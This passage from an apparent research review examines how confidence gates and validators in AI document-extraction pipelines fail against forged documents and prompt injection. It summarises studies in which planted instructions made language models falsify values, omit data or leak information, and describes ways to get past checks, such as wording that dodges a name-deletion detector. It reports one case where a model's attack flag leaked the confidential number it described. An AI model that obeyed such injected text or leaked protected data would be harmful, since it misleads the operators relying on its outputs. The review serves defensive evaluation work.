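The gate lowers overall accuracy once the attack share passes about 46%, where s and m for the whole batch are equal. Few businesses are likely to receive that many forgeries. In the more realistic rows for 1% and 5%, the gate raises accuracy by about three points, almost the same gain as with no attacks. But at a 5% share, attacks already cause two-thirds of the released errors. Average accuracy understates the damage further if an attacker's false values cost more than accidental errors, as they would when the attacker chooses the amount of a payment.

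### A gate that helps each group and hurts the whole

A gate can also lower overall accuracy while raising it on both honest and attacked inputs. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens because the gate changes the proportions of honest and attacked inputs among the accepted outputs.

Forged documents are often tidier than real scans. A forger can use a computer to make a sharp, straight invoice with every field filled in, whereas an honest supplier may send a creased photograph. A gate that factors in legibility could therefore hold back many honest pages and few forgeries. In another invented example, 20% of inputs are again attacked, and such a gate releases 50% of the outputs from honest inputs and 95% of those from attacked inputs. Filtering raises accuracy from 95% to 97% on honest inputs and from 40% to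 42% on attacked ones.

| | Honest | Attacked | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Released | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Released and correct | 388 | 80 | 468 |
| Raw accuracy | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Accepted accuracy | 97% | 42% | 79% |

Accuracy rises by two points in each group, but attacked inputs make up 20% of the batch and 32% of the releases. They are 55 points less accurate than honest inputs before filtering, so their larger share lowers overall accuracy by 6.7 points. Together, the two effects reduce accuracy by 4.7 points, from 84.0% to 79.3%. In the formula, s is greater than m in each group, but for the whole batch s is 0.56 and m is 0.76.

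The gate reduces the number of released errors from 160 to 122. If the same number of outputs, 410, were chosen for review at random, only about 94 errors would be released. Reviewers would then receive about 66 wrong outputs instead of the 38 this gate sends them.

In this example, accepted outputs become less accurate overall than unfiltered ones once the attack share reaches about 4.4%, compared with 46% in the previous example, even though this gate raises accuracy on attacked inputs and the other lowered it. This happens because the gate's coverage differs between honest and attacked inputs. If it released the same proportion of each, their mix would not change, and the accuracy gains on both would raise overall accuracy. So a test that measures accuracy within each type of document without comparing coverage could miss the problem.

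### How confidence gates treat groups unequally

The pass rates in both examples are invented, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured the same kind of divergence between groups of honest inputs in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained classifiers on five datasets where a misleading clue usually goes along with the right answer. They divided each dataset into groups by answer and clue, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

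Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. In the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the results varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. That group was blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples.
- On three datasets, accuracy in the worst group rose over some of the range and fell over the rest. One of these used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lung. Patients with fluid often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube, and it then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device. These include the patients whom nobody has treated yet.
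- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell to 50%. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%.

A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A gate with threshold τ releases right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less, and withholds everything between. Accuracy at the threshold is therefore

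A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

They proved that raising the threshold always improves a group's accuracy if its raw accuracy is at least 50%, and always worsens it otherwise. The proof assumes that the margin distribution is symmetric about its mean and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Bell curves and uniform distributions meet both conditions.

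A calculation with bell curves shows why. If 40% of a group's answers are right, its margins centre slightly below zero, so the tail of confident wrong answers is larger than the tail of confident right ones. Withholding the answers in the middle leaves only the tails. With a threshold of one standard deviation, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%. The same threshold raises a group with 95% raw accuracy to 99.5%, if its margins have the same spread. These figures are illustrative, but they are close to the honest and attacked columns of the first example, even though this calculation doesn't use hand-picked pass rates.

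Raw accuracy below 50% is unusual for a group of honest documents, but a competent attacker aims for it. The result applies only to confidence scores whose margins have a particular shape. Two of the datasets with mixed results fell outside it because their worst groups were more than 50% accurate and had margins skewed towards confident errors. The result also doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail validator, which can raise accuracy in a mostly wrong group as long as s is greater than m in that group.

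Jones and colleagues also compared each gate with a hypothetical one that releases the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but has the same pass rates in every group. The real gates did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst groups. In the first invented example, the hypothetical gate would have an s of 0.88 and an m of 0.75 in every group. Overall accepted accuracy would still be 86%, but accepted accuracy on attacked inputs would be 44% instead of 34%.

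That standard is hard to meet when the groups' accuracy differs widely before filtering. Jones and colleagues proved that, if both groups are more than 50% accurate, the worst group can meet it only with enough answers near zero confidence, which are the first that a rising threshold rejects. If the worst group's error rate is 30% and everyone else's is 5%, its share of answers near zero confidence must be at least six times theirs, which it won't be if the group's mistakes are confident.

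Their remedy was a training method called group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. It brought the groups' initial accuracies closer together, and raising the threshold then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. But group DRO needs a group label for each training example. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises a related objection, that existing methods for making abstention fair usually check a few broad groups and can miss disparities between smaller ones. An operator can't reliably label attacked inputs, because any forgery they recognised would not be in the batch.

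### Raising the threshold

The usual response to disappointing accuracy is to make the gate stricter. Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem, described in the first section, shows that this is safe only if the scores have no "inversion zone", a band more accurate than everything above it. The proof uses the fact that accuracy above the old threshold is a weighted average of the removed band's accuracy and the accuracy of what remains. A pass-or-fail validator has only two bands, failures and passes, so the condition reduces to s being at least as large as m.

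Doku regards the theorem as straightforward and spends most of the paper testing when real scores satisfy it. In one test, a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Accuracy was 35% with no gate and rose each time the gate was tightened, reaching 98.6% for the most confident 0.9% of cases. In online advertising data, where the score used hand-picked weights, 9.3% of sessions in the low band led to a purchase or other conversion, compared with 6.9% in the middle band. A score fitted to the data removed this inversion.

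The clearest failure came from a model that predicted how users would rate films. Its confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had for the user and the film, but a long history doesn't help if the user's tastes have changed since. For new users, withholding the least confident predictions steadily reduced the error. But when the model learned from older ratings and predicted later ones, the typical error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as the gate withheld 10% of predictions, then rose to 1.035 at 25%, which was worse than no gate.

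Doku then re-estimated the thresholds on recent data, which made the average error slightly worse. New thresholds can't fix a score that ranks the predictions wrongly. Using disagreement among five models as the score worked better. It reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when 25% of predictions were withheld, although the error rose slightly at one point as more were withheld. The differences are small, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset and that all the tests were offline.

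Doku sensibly recommends checking for inversions on held-out data before using a gate, but the check applies only to the mixture of inputs in that sample, and the high-confidence bands can be small enough for a few attacks to overturn the result. In the hospital data, the top band held 233 cases and was 93.9% accurate, and the next held 424 and was 86.1% accurate. Suppose someone added 25 fabricated records, and each led to a wrong pathway with a score in the top band. That band's accuracy would fall to about 85%, below that of the next band. The fabricated records would make up 0.25% of the total, and tightening the gate to release only the top band would then lower accuracy.

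## Why do attacked inputs pass checks built for accidental errors?

Most validators are designed to detect accidental errors. They work because accidents are unrelated to the check, so few of the wrong values they produce pass it. An attacker can deliberately choose a wrong value that passes. Stopping this requires a different kind of check, one that verifies where the value came from.

### Detecting errors and authenticating a source

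Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated with the Luhn formula. Software starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For the invented number 48264, the total is 4 + 7 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 20, so it passes. If a scanner reads the 8 as a 3, the total is 19 and the number fails. Changing any single digit changes the last digit of the total, so the formula catches every single-digit error. It also catches swaps of neighbouring digits, except 09 for 90 and the reverse. A number made up at random passes one time in ten.

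International bank account numbers (IBANs) have two check digits and a test based on division by 97, so about one random number in 97 passes. If correct numbers always pass, s/m is about 97 for random errors, so the gate multiplies the ratio of right to wrong account numbers by about 97.

But a fraudster submits their own account number rather than a random one. A bank issued it with the correct check digits, so it passes every time. For these wrong values m is 1, so the gate leaves the ratio of right to wrong values unchanged. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic images and fraud, cites accountancy guidance on invoice fraud in which criminals combine a supplier's compromised correspondence with altered payment instructions. The account in those instructions has to be real for the criminals to receive the money.

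A longer checksum has the same weakness if anyone can compute it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes software that checks accounting records. Each record stores a long checksum of its source document, called a hash, which is computed with a public formula. On 33 made-up records, the software accepted the two sound ones and rejected all 31 faulty ones, including a case where the source text was changed but the stored hash wasn't. The paper points out that an attacker who controls both the document and the hash can replace them together, so the hash can't authenticate the document in that case.

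A keyed authentication code detects deliberate changes. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the code depends on both the message and the key. Someone who changes the amount but doesn't have the key can't compute the matching code, and a guess at a 128-bit code has about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of being right. The formula can be as public as Luhn's because the protection comes from the secret key.

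Even then, the code only shows that a holder of the key approved the message. A supplier who inflates a bill can authenticate it with a valid key. In *BeTaL-GBI*, Spivey and Huang (2026) make a related point about digital signatures, which use a private key instead of a shared one. They built a signed ledger of identity records that had a valid structure but tied one entry to the wrong identity. The test used synthetic data and shows only that such a record is possible.

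When documents arrive with no code or signature, a gate can check only their contents. An attacked document can pass those checks in four ways, and several may apply to the same document.

### The forged document is consistent

In the first section's invented forgery, the running-balance check passed because the account holder had changed the closing balance to match the false payroll line. Lonkar lists similar equations for other documents. Net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions, plus any additions, and a loan balance should equal the previous balance plus interest, minus the payment. A forger can satisfy these equations in the same way, by changing the other figures to match.

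A forger may not need to change any numbers. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine financial documents belonging to the first author. AI agents replaced the owner's identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants, producing 134 forged files. The agents left every amount, date and balance unchanged, so any sum that balanced in the original also balanced in the forgery. The files misstated whose money it was, which arithmetic checks don't test.

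The forgeries did contain other contradictions, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Ren and colleagues knowingly left in these contradictions, which their editing tool had introduced. Of the 132 files for which reviewers returned judgements, 23 contradicted themselves, 78 contradicted only another file from the same applicant, and 31 had no contradiction that the researchers could find. A validator that read one file at a time could have found a contradiction in 17% of the files, and one that compared files could have found one in up to 77%. These shares depend on the editing tool, and a more careful forger could leave fewer contradictions for either kind of validator to find.

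Genuine documents can fail consistency checks that a forgery passes. Lonkar notes that genuine documents may contain rounding, reversals and non-standard accounting conventions, and Hemmer and colleagues found genuine receipts that didn't add up. If an operator widens the tolerance to let these documents through, forgeries can also contain larger discrepancies and still pass.

### The extractor copies a false statement accurately

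Many gates compare the output with its source, but a faithful copy of a false statement matches its source perfectly.

*WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating question answering in companies, has a language model break each answer into claims and look for support in the retrieved passages. The model's instructions define the score as a measure of support from those passages rather than factual correctness. If a retrieved passage is false, an answer that repeats it can get full marks.

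*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that a model rewarded during training for passing this kind of check learns to copy, because the checker rarely marks copied sentences as unsupported. The paper is about poor writing rather than fraud. But if copying is the surest way to pass, text that an attacker planted on the page will pass as easily as the rest of it.

The clearest measurement comes from access control, the rules for who may do what to which records. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to turn written policies into a formal graph of permissions and prohibitions that software can enforce. In tests on four ordinary policy documents, the system's output matched the reference exactly for 97.3% to 99.6% of the sentences, depending on the document.

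A separate verifier then checks whether the graph reflects every sentence, whether users and resources have the right types, whether any permission conflicts with a prohibition, whether each automatic-response rule has both a trigger and a response, and whether any entries are redundant. Habib and colleagues tested the verifier by corrupting finished graphs in 918 ways, and it detected 915 of the corruptions.

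One type of corruption added a false permission that had no source sentence. In the first run, the verifier missed all of these in two of the four documents, because it derived its tests from the source sentences and none of them mentioned the new permission. Habib and colleagues then required every permission and prohibition to cite a source sentence. With that rule applied to all four documents, the verifier caught all 120 false permissions.

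They next tested an attacker who can edit the policy document before extraction, by adding 24 adversarial sentences to the policy of a conference-management system. The extractor produced the attacker's intended permission for 16 of them (67%). For 19 of them (79%), it produced a well-formed entry, which the verifier accepts by construction because it has the right types and a supporting source sentence. At least three of those 19 entries weren't what the attacker had intended, but no legitimate author had written them either.

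The 79% comes from only 24 sentences, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 91% (a Wilson interval, calculated here from the published counts). The interval reflects chance variation but not how the sentences were chosen. Habib and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, and someone with more time or skill might write more effective ones.

The verifier caught every false permission that lacked a source sentence, but it would pass all 19 entries that had one. Requiring a source sentence doesn't stop these entries, because the attacker supplies the sentence. A better extractor wouldn't help either, since it would copy the attacker's sentence more reliably. Spivey and Huang's gate has the same limit. It refused all 512 outputs from a simulated forger, but each of those outputs cited evidence that didn't exist. A forger who can add evidence to the file can cite that evidence instead.

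Some accidental errors also pass this verifier. Habib and colleagues widened permissions from one item to the whole record that contains it, and the verifier detected only 11 of 120 cases. In their example, permission to edit a patient's ID number becomes permission to edit the entire record, including the password and security question. The widened entry still has valid types, a source sentence and no conflicts. A trial check that compared each entry with the wording of its source caught 114 of the 120, but also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of the sound entries. The trial check works well for misreadings, but an attacker's sentence that names exactly the permission the attacker wants would presumably pass it too.

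Habib and colleagues also loaded one extracted graph into reference software from NIST, and it made all 55 access decisions they expected. They had derived those decisions from the same graph, so the test shows that the software can enforce what the system extracts. If the graph had contained a false permission, the expected decisions would have included it too.

### The extractor and the validator misread the same document

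A second model is useful on unaltered documents because some of its mistakes differ from the first model's, but it helps less when both models read a document that someone has altered to mislead them.

Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, altered documents to mislead one model, LayoutLMv3, and then tested other models on them. The attacker could change the text, the image and the boxes that mark where each piece of text sits on the page. On a set of scanned forms, changing all three lowered LayoutLMv2's F1 score by 55.5 points, GeoLayoutLM's by 53.6 and ERNIE-Layout's by only 6.7.

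Random alterations of the same kinds were enough to cause most of this damage. They lowered the three models' scores by 40.8, 49.1 and 4.5 points, and targeting LayoutLMv3 added about 15, 4 and 2 points to those drops. The models are also older, and the sender of a document doesn't normally control the position boxes, which recognition software generates.

The scores also don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer. If an altered page makes two models give different wrong answers, an agreement check sends the page to a person. An attacker can get a false value through only if both models return it.

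A study of industrial paperwork suggests how often this could happen. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models produce structured documents for six tasks, such as extracting compliance data from suppliers' quotes and classifying hazards from safety sheets. They placed malicious instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). When attackers controlled only the source document, the rate was 57.0%.

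The attacks had five aims. The table gives the range of success rates across the tasks and the average rate for two of the models. (The 63% is worked out from GPT-4o's overall average.)

| Aim of the attack | Range across tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a true value with a false one | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Leave out required information | 27–78% | 63% | 5% |
| Break the required format | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
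| Leak information | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
| Override the original instructions | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |

The overall figure of 65.1% depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five were small open-weight models that each averaged above 83%, while GPT-4o averaged 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 10.7%. (Watson and colleagues give two different version numbers for the Claude model.) False values were the most successful attack on every task, and the only one that often worked on Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that an order to ignore earlier instructions is easier to recognise than a request to correct a value, which resembles ordinary use.

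Suppose a gate had used GPT-4o as the extractor and Claude as a second reader, and released a value whenever they agreed. GPT-4o gave the false value in all of its falsification trials and Claude in 45%. If both models saw the same attacks, the gate would have released the false value about 45% of the time, compared with every time without Claude. It would have released far fewer false values if the models' mistakes were unrelated and rarely matched.

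Watson and colleagues do not describe checking the outputs with a validator, gate or review step. They gave the models a schema that barred extra fields, but attacks on the format succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. Software enforcing the schema should have prevented those successes. Watson and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the output contained a known marker of that attack. The 65.1% is therefore the rate at which attacks changed what the models wrote, and the share that a gate would have released is unknown.

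A gate would probably stop some of these attacks. A schema check would reject broken formats, and it would catch missing information if the schema required those fields. But it would pass a false value in the right format. A check that searched the document for the value would also pass it if the value appeared in the malicious text. So format and text checks are least likely to stop the attacks that succeeded most often. An arithmetic check might catch a false total if the line items stayed the same.

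A model can sometimes warn of an attack itself. In one procurement trial, Claude ignored an instruction to change a quoted price, reported the true total of $11,040, and described the suspected attack in a field for compliance flags. A gate could send any output with such a flag to a person if it were designed to read that field. But Claude's flags weren't always safe to pass on. In another trial, its report of an attempt to leak a confidential reference number included the number.

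### The validator relies on what the attacker wrote

Some checks rely on statements about a document instead of testing the document itself. The accounting software described earlier requires each record to have labelled evidence, resolved exceptions and a sign-off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* acknowledges that a record can pass even if its evidence is falsely labelled "supported", its exceptions are falsely marked "addressed" and its sign-off flag is false. An attacker who can fill in those fields can therefore pass the check without doing the work they describe.

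In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) measured this problem in software that probes web services for security holes. After each probe, the software uses the service's response to determine whether it has found a real vulnerability. An attacker who controls the response can try to make the software confirm a vulnerability that isn't there. As with a forged invoice, the validator checks material that the attacker wrote.

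The software had 15 fixed rules for confirming a finding, and Fujiyama and Shamim could forge confirmations under nine of them. All nine relied on text or structure that the attacker could write. The other six relied on something out of the attacker's reach, such as a secret the tester generated or a value read back separately from the server. The complexity of a rule made no difference. A rule that used 14 fixed values resisted attack, but one that used a single threshold could be forged.

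To test this explanation, they wrote down predictions for 16 other rules before attacking them, and 13 were right. After one of the wrong predictions, they let the attacker insert line breaks, and all 16 predictions were then right. They report both scores. They also used the idea to mark 10,340 rules in public templates for security scanners as open to attack. Automated forgeries defeated 10,325 of them, although these tests used the rules' written specifications rather than live systems. Almost 96% of all the rules in the templates check only what the scanned system writes.

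By this standard, most checks in a document gate are open to attack if the attacker wrote the document. Format rules, sums and searches for a value on the page all rely on material the sender supplied. In Jin and colleagues' gate, 88% of the influence on the score came from a value's position and legibility, and the sender controls both. The gate compares the position with past pages, but a forger who edits a genuine document can keep its layout, as Ren and colleagues' editing tool did.

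Improving the rule didn't solve the problem in Fujiyama and Shamim's tests. They wrote six versions of a check for sensitive data that a service exposes without a login, and each version failed on some attacker-written response. Two versions withstood ordinary English sentences, but they also flagged 79% and 66% of unaltered responses. Fujiyama and Shamim conclude that the task itself is the problem, because any version has to decide from data that the attacker wrote.

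### When passing either check is enough

A builder may hope that two imperfect checks will cover for each other. Whether they do depends on how the gate combines them. If it releases an output that passes either check, the pass rate of wrong outputs is

m(either) = m₁ + m₂ − m(both),

which can't be lower than the larger of m₁ and m₂. An attacker can pick the weaker check and ignore the other. If the gate requires both, the pass rate is m(both), which can't be higher than the smaller of the two.

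Fujiyama and Shamim compared a fixed rule, a majority vote by a panel of language models, and a combination that confirmed a finding if either did. The second column of the table shows what share of 31 findings that the software had labelled as real each method confirmed. The third shows how often each method confirmed a false finding when the evidence had been attacked.

| Arrangement | Findings confirmed | Attacked evidence confirmed |
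|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 97% |
| Panel of language models | 55% | 6% |
| Either one | 100% | 99% |

On ordinary evidence, the combination looks better than the panel because it confirms all the findings instead of about half. Under attack, it is slightly worse than the rule alone. If every false finding came with attacked evidence, s/m would be about 9 for the panel alone but 1.00/0.99 for the combination, so the combined gate would barely change the accuracy of what it released.

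The rule scored 100% in the second column partly because the software's own rules had decided which findings counted as real. Most of the evidence came from a single application. The judges were all small or medium-sized open-weight models, so stronger models might score higher than 55%.

The panel's 6% may also be too favourable. It comes from a fixed list of attacks, averaged over different amounts of attacker-written text. The rule typically failed when the attacker controlled 2% of the response, whereas the median for the language models was 50%. But when Fujiyama and Shamim searched for the smallest successful attack on each of four judges, they changed the verdict in 8 or 9 of 12 cases. They tested the judges individually, so this result doesn't give a rate for the panel.

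Document gates can contain either-or rules that aren't labelled as such. To keep more receipts, Hemmer and colleagues retried an extraction until one version passed, which means a document is released if any attempt satisfies the checks. If a gate lets a high confidence score override a failed sum, an attacker can pass it with either a high score or a sum that passes.

Requiring an input to pass both checks is safer. Fujiyama and Shamim report that this was the only combination that improved robustness, but that it confirmed none of the findings. They appear to mean a stricter version of the rule, which confirmed nothing on its own. The original rule confirmed all 31 findings, so requiring it and the panel to agree would have left the panel's 55% unchanged. By the formula above, attacks would have passed both about 4% of the time, only slightly less often than the 6% for the panel alone.

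Adding requirements adds little protection if the attacker can meet them all. Another rule in the same software confirmed a finding only when three conditions all held. On 58% of 200 responses, an attacker who controlled one field could satisfy the rule, because the other conditions already held. An attacker who controlled three fields could satisfy it on every response. An invoice gate has the same weakness if it requires a valid format, a balanced total and a match for every value on the page, since a consistent forgery meets all three requirements.

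## What happened to accuracy when gates were tested on attacked inputs?

A brief literature search found no published test that ran a complete document pipeline, with an extractor, validators and human reviewers, on attacked documents and compared accepted accuracy with raw accuracy. The search was too limited to rule one out. Such a test would be the direct way to find out whether a gate improves accuracy under attack. Some attacked inputs will pass almost any gate built for accidental errors, but accepted accuracy can still rise if the gate stops enough of the others.

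*MADP* describes a complete pipeline that sends a document to a reviewer if it fails validation or if its confidence falls below a threshold, typically 80% to 90%. The operator can vary the threshold by document type, field importance and supplier reliability. Reviewers' corrections update the extractor's prompts and carry over to similar documents still in the queue. A test on attacked inputs would have to cover these features too, because a forger may pose as a reliable supplier and one mistaken correction could affect other documents.

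The closest experiments tested gates on short texts, engine sensors, search results, shared memories and reports about hackers. They are relevant to parts of a document pipeline because they show whether a check separates right outputs from wrong ones under attack, and what happens after it rejects something. But we can't use them to predict the error rate of an invoice system, which would receive different attacks and have people reviewing the rejected outputs.

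### Withholding the most suspicious answers

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil (2026) tested a gate on Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one answer from a fixed list, such as positive, neutral or negative. An extractor does the same when it fills in a category field. Khan and Akhil altered 566 synthetic texts in 81 ways. Some alterations added an instruction, or a claim that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer. Others inserted invisible characters or buried the text in filler.

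The version of Laya used to test the gate got 87.1% of the unaltered texts right. When a newly worded instruction changed its answer, it gave the false answer a median probability of 0.97, and 69% of these false answers scored above 0.9. A gate that released everything above 0.9 would therefore release 69% of these errors (m = 69%).

Khan and Akhil compared confidence with checks that test whether the answer changes when the input is altered. One check deletes every option's name from the text, because most of the injected sentences work by naming the answer the attacker wants. Another reverses the order of the options, and a third removes one sentence at a time. They ran the checks on a mixed stream of unaltered texts and attacks that they had held back while designing their defences. Without a gate, 67.7% of the answers in this stream were right.

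The table's second column shows the accuracy of the remaining answers after each check withheld the most suspicious 20%. The other two columns show the results when Khan and Akhil set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on familiar kinds of text, then applied it to a new set of options and to texts in other languages.

| Check | Accuracy after withholding 20% | Successful attacks flagged | False alarms |
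|---|---|---|---|
| Delete option names | 79.5% | 67% | 8% |
| Confidence | 73.4% | 45% | 15% |
| Reverse the options | 73.1% | 46% | 18% |
| Remove one sentence at a time | 67.9% | 20% | 14% |

All four checks raised accuracy, but removing one sentence at a time raised it only 0.2 points above the 67.7% expected on average from withholding a random 20% of answers. Its figures imply that s and m were both about 0.80. Deleting option names worked much better, with an s of about 0.94 and an m of about 0.51. A perfect check that withheld only wrong answers would have reached 84.6%.

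Even with the best check, a fifth of the released answers were wrong. That check scored an AUROC of 0.95 at detecting attacks that used sentences it hadn't seen before, but only 0.46 on invisible characters and filler, which is no better than chance. Confidence scored 0.84 on those attacks, so an operator who expected both kinds would need more than one check.

The last column shows how a threshold's false alarm rate can change between domains. An operator who planned for 50 false alarms per 1,000 honest documents would have received between 80 and 180, depending on the check. Some of the extra alarms may have been useful, because the model made more honest mistakes in the new domain. It was right on 82.0% of texts with the new options and 72.5% of texts in other languages, compared with 93.6% of familiar kinds of text. But the operator would still need more reviewers than planned, and loosening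 the threshold to reduce their workload would let more attacks through.

These results come from synthetic texts that language models labeled, and the attacks didn't adapt to the checks. An attacker who knew about the name-deleting check could paste in an option's description without its name, leaving the check nothing to delete. That tactic produced the attacker's answer on 16.6% of the items the model had got right.

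### A validator that made safe answers harmful

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested software that decides when simulated jet engines need maintenance. A predictor uses sensor readings to estimate how many more cycles an engine can run, with a margin of error. A language model, called the planner, then chooses whether to maintain the engine now, inspect it or do nothing.

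The software has two gates. The monitor runs before the planner and compares each estimate of an engine's remaining life with recent estimates for the same engine. Remaining life can't rise, and it can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the monitor sends an estimate to a person if it strays too far from this pattern. The validator runs after the planner. It applies a fixed policy to the estimate and rejects the planner's decision if the policy gives a different one. The planner gets one retry, and if that fails, a person decides.

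Under the fixed policy, an engine needs immediate maintenance if the top of its estimated range is below 25 cycles, and no action if the bottom is above 60. Every other engine needs an inspection.

The main sensor attack adds the same small disturbance to every set of readings. It lowers the estimates by an average of 65 cycles, so healthy engines seem about to fail. A text attack plants false instructions in the maintenance manuals that the planner consults. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, and how many decisions went to a person when there was no attack. The planner received the same prompt, which states the decision rule, in all five arrangements.

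| Arrangement | Sensor attack succeeded | Text attack succeeded | Unattacked decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 54% | 29% | none |
| Validator only | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor only | 8% | 26% | 8% |
| Both gates | 12% | 0% | 8% |
| Both gates, no retry | 8% | 0% | 46% |

Adding the validator alone raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. It happened in five steps:

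1. The attacker disturbs the readings, and the estimate falls so far that the fixed policy calls for immediate maintenance in all 300 trials.
2. The planner sees the false estimate but hedges in 102 of the trials by ordering an inspection, which does no harm.
3. The validator applies the policy to the same false estimate, gets "maintain now", and rejects the inspection because it doesn't match.
4. The software asks the planner again and supplies the decision that the policy calls for. The planner changes its answer to "maintain now".
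5. The new answer matches the policy, so the validator releases it.

The other 12% of cases were presumably engines that really were close to failure, for which immediate maintenance was right.

Here the validator rejected the safe answers and passed the harmful ones, so s was lower than m. A gate that only withheld outputs would have sent the 102 inspections to people. The retry instead changed them to orders for immediate maintenance, so the system acted on more wrong decisions than it would have with no gate. Hemmer and colleagues' retries on unattacked receipts also lowered accuracy, but only by a few points, because no attacker was choosing the answer that would pass.

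An extractor could fail in the same way. Suppose a forger inflates the line items on an invoice but leaves the true total at the bottom. The extractor returns the true total, which doesn't match the sum of the items, so the check fails and the software reprompts the extractor for a total that does. The extractor then returns the inflated figure, which passes. Sending the first failure to a person would have exposed the mismatch.

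Adding the monitor reduced the sensor attack's success rate to 12%, because it stopped most of the false estimates before they reached the planner. With the monitor alone, the rate was slightly lower, at 8%. When a false estimate got past the monitor, the planner might have ordered a harmless inspection, but the validator and the retry changed that order to immediate maintenance.

Removing the retry also lowered the attack success rate to 8%, but then 46% of unattacked decisions went to a person. The planner often departs from the policy even on clean data, and the retry corrects it. Keeping the retry therefore reduces unnecessary review by 38 percentage points but raises attack success by 4.

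The validator did much better against the text attack, which can change the planner's decision but not the sensor readings. It therefore had a sound estimate to work from, and no attack on the decision succeeded. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this is true by definition, because they count an attack as successful only if the decision differs from the policy, and the validator rejects every such decision. The validator doesn't compare other fields, so when the planted text changed a part number, a technician's certification or a service date instead, the attack succeeded 18% of the time with or without the validator.

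### Filtering before and after selection

Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, used the same check at two points in a system that answers questions from web pages. The check was a small model that scored how likely each passage was to be filler or written to mislead. In the system, a ranking program picks the ten passages that best match a question, and a language model answers from them. The researchers took 200 questions with ten real passages each and added clickbait written by another language model.

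| Arrangement | Accuracy, one-third fake | Accuracy, two-thirds fake |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 28% |
| Filter after ranking | 78% | 23% |
| Filter before ranking | 84% | 83% |

Accuracy with no fake passages was 84%. The filter raised accuracy in three of the four tests. It failed in the fourth, where it was applied after ranking and two-thirds of the passages were fake. The ranking program ranked the fakes highly, so they made up 92% of the top ten. The filter removed nearly all of them, which left the language model an average of 0.8 passages per question. Accuracy in that test was 23%, no better than with no gate. The five-point difference amounts to ten questions and could be chance.

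The check itself worked well in both positions. At most 2.5% of the passages that reached the language model were fake. When the filter ran before ranking, though, the program could fill the top ten with real passages. This took three checks for each passage delivered.

Accuracy also depended on the threshold. At a stricter standard for calling a passage fake, the check passed about 99% of real passages and 4% of fakes. Those rates would be excellent for a document gate, but with 20 fakes per question, nearly one got through on average, and accuracy was 73% instead of 83%. A few attacked inputs can greatly reduce accuracy when the attacker can submit many and one output depends on several inputs.

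An invoice gate can't replace a rejected invoice with another one, so it sends the invoice to a person, whereas this system answered from whatever passages were left. The 23% is therefore the accuracy of all its answers. A gate that withheld answers when too few passages were left might have been more accurate on the answers it accepted. The closest document equivalent is a system that gathers several files about one applicant or supplier. If most of those files are forged, removing the suspicious ones won't leave enough to decide on.

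Ghadamyari and Habibi also tested instructions hidden in web pages. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, these attacks succeeded on 27.9% of 986 questions. Cleaning the pages and asking for citations cut this to 13.6%, and adding the check cut it to 5.7%. But cleaning helped attacks that broke up the instructions with invisible characters. These had succeeded on only 1 of 109 pages, because the characters also confused the language model, but they succeeded on 35 once cleaning removed the characters. A document pipeline that tidies text before extraction could repair a faulty attack in the same way.

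*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that a gate caused more harm than the attack. The paper studied memories that several AI agents or people share. Such a memory stores records and links between them, and software uses the links to pick which records an agent reads. An attacker with permission to write to the memory can add links that change the selection. The agent may then read the wrong records, but they are all genuine, so checking who wrote each one doesn't reveal the attack.

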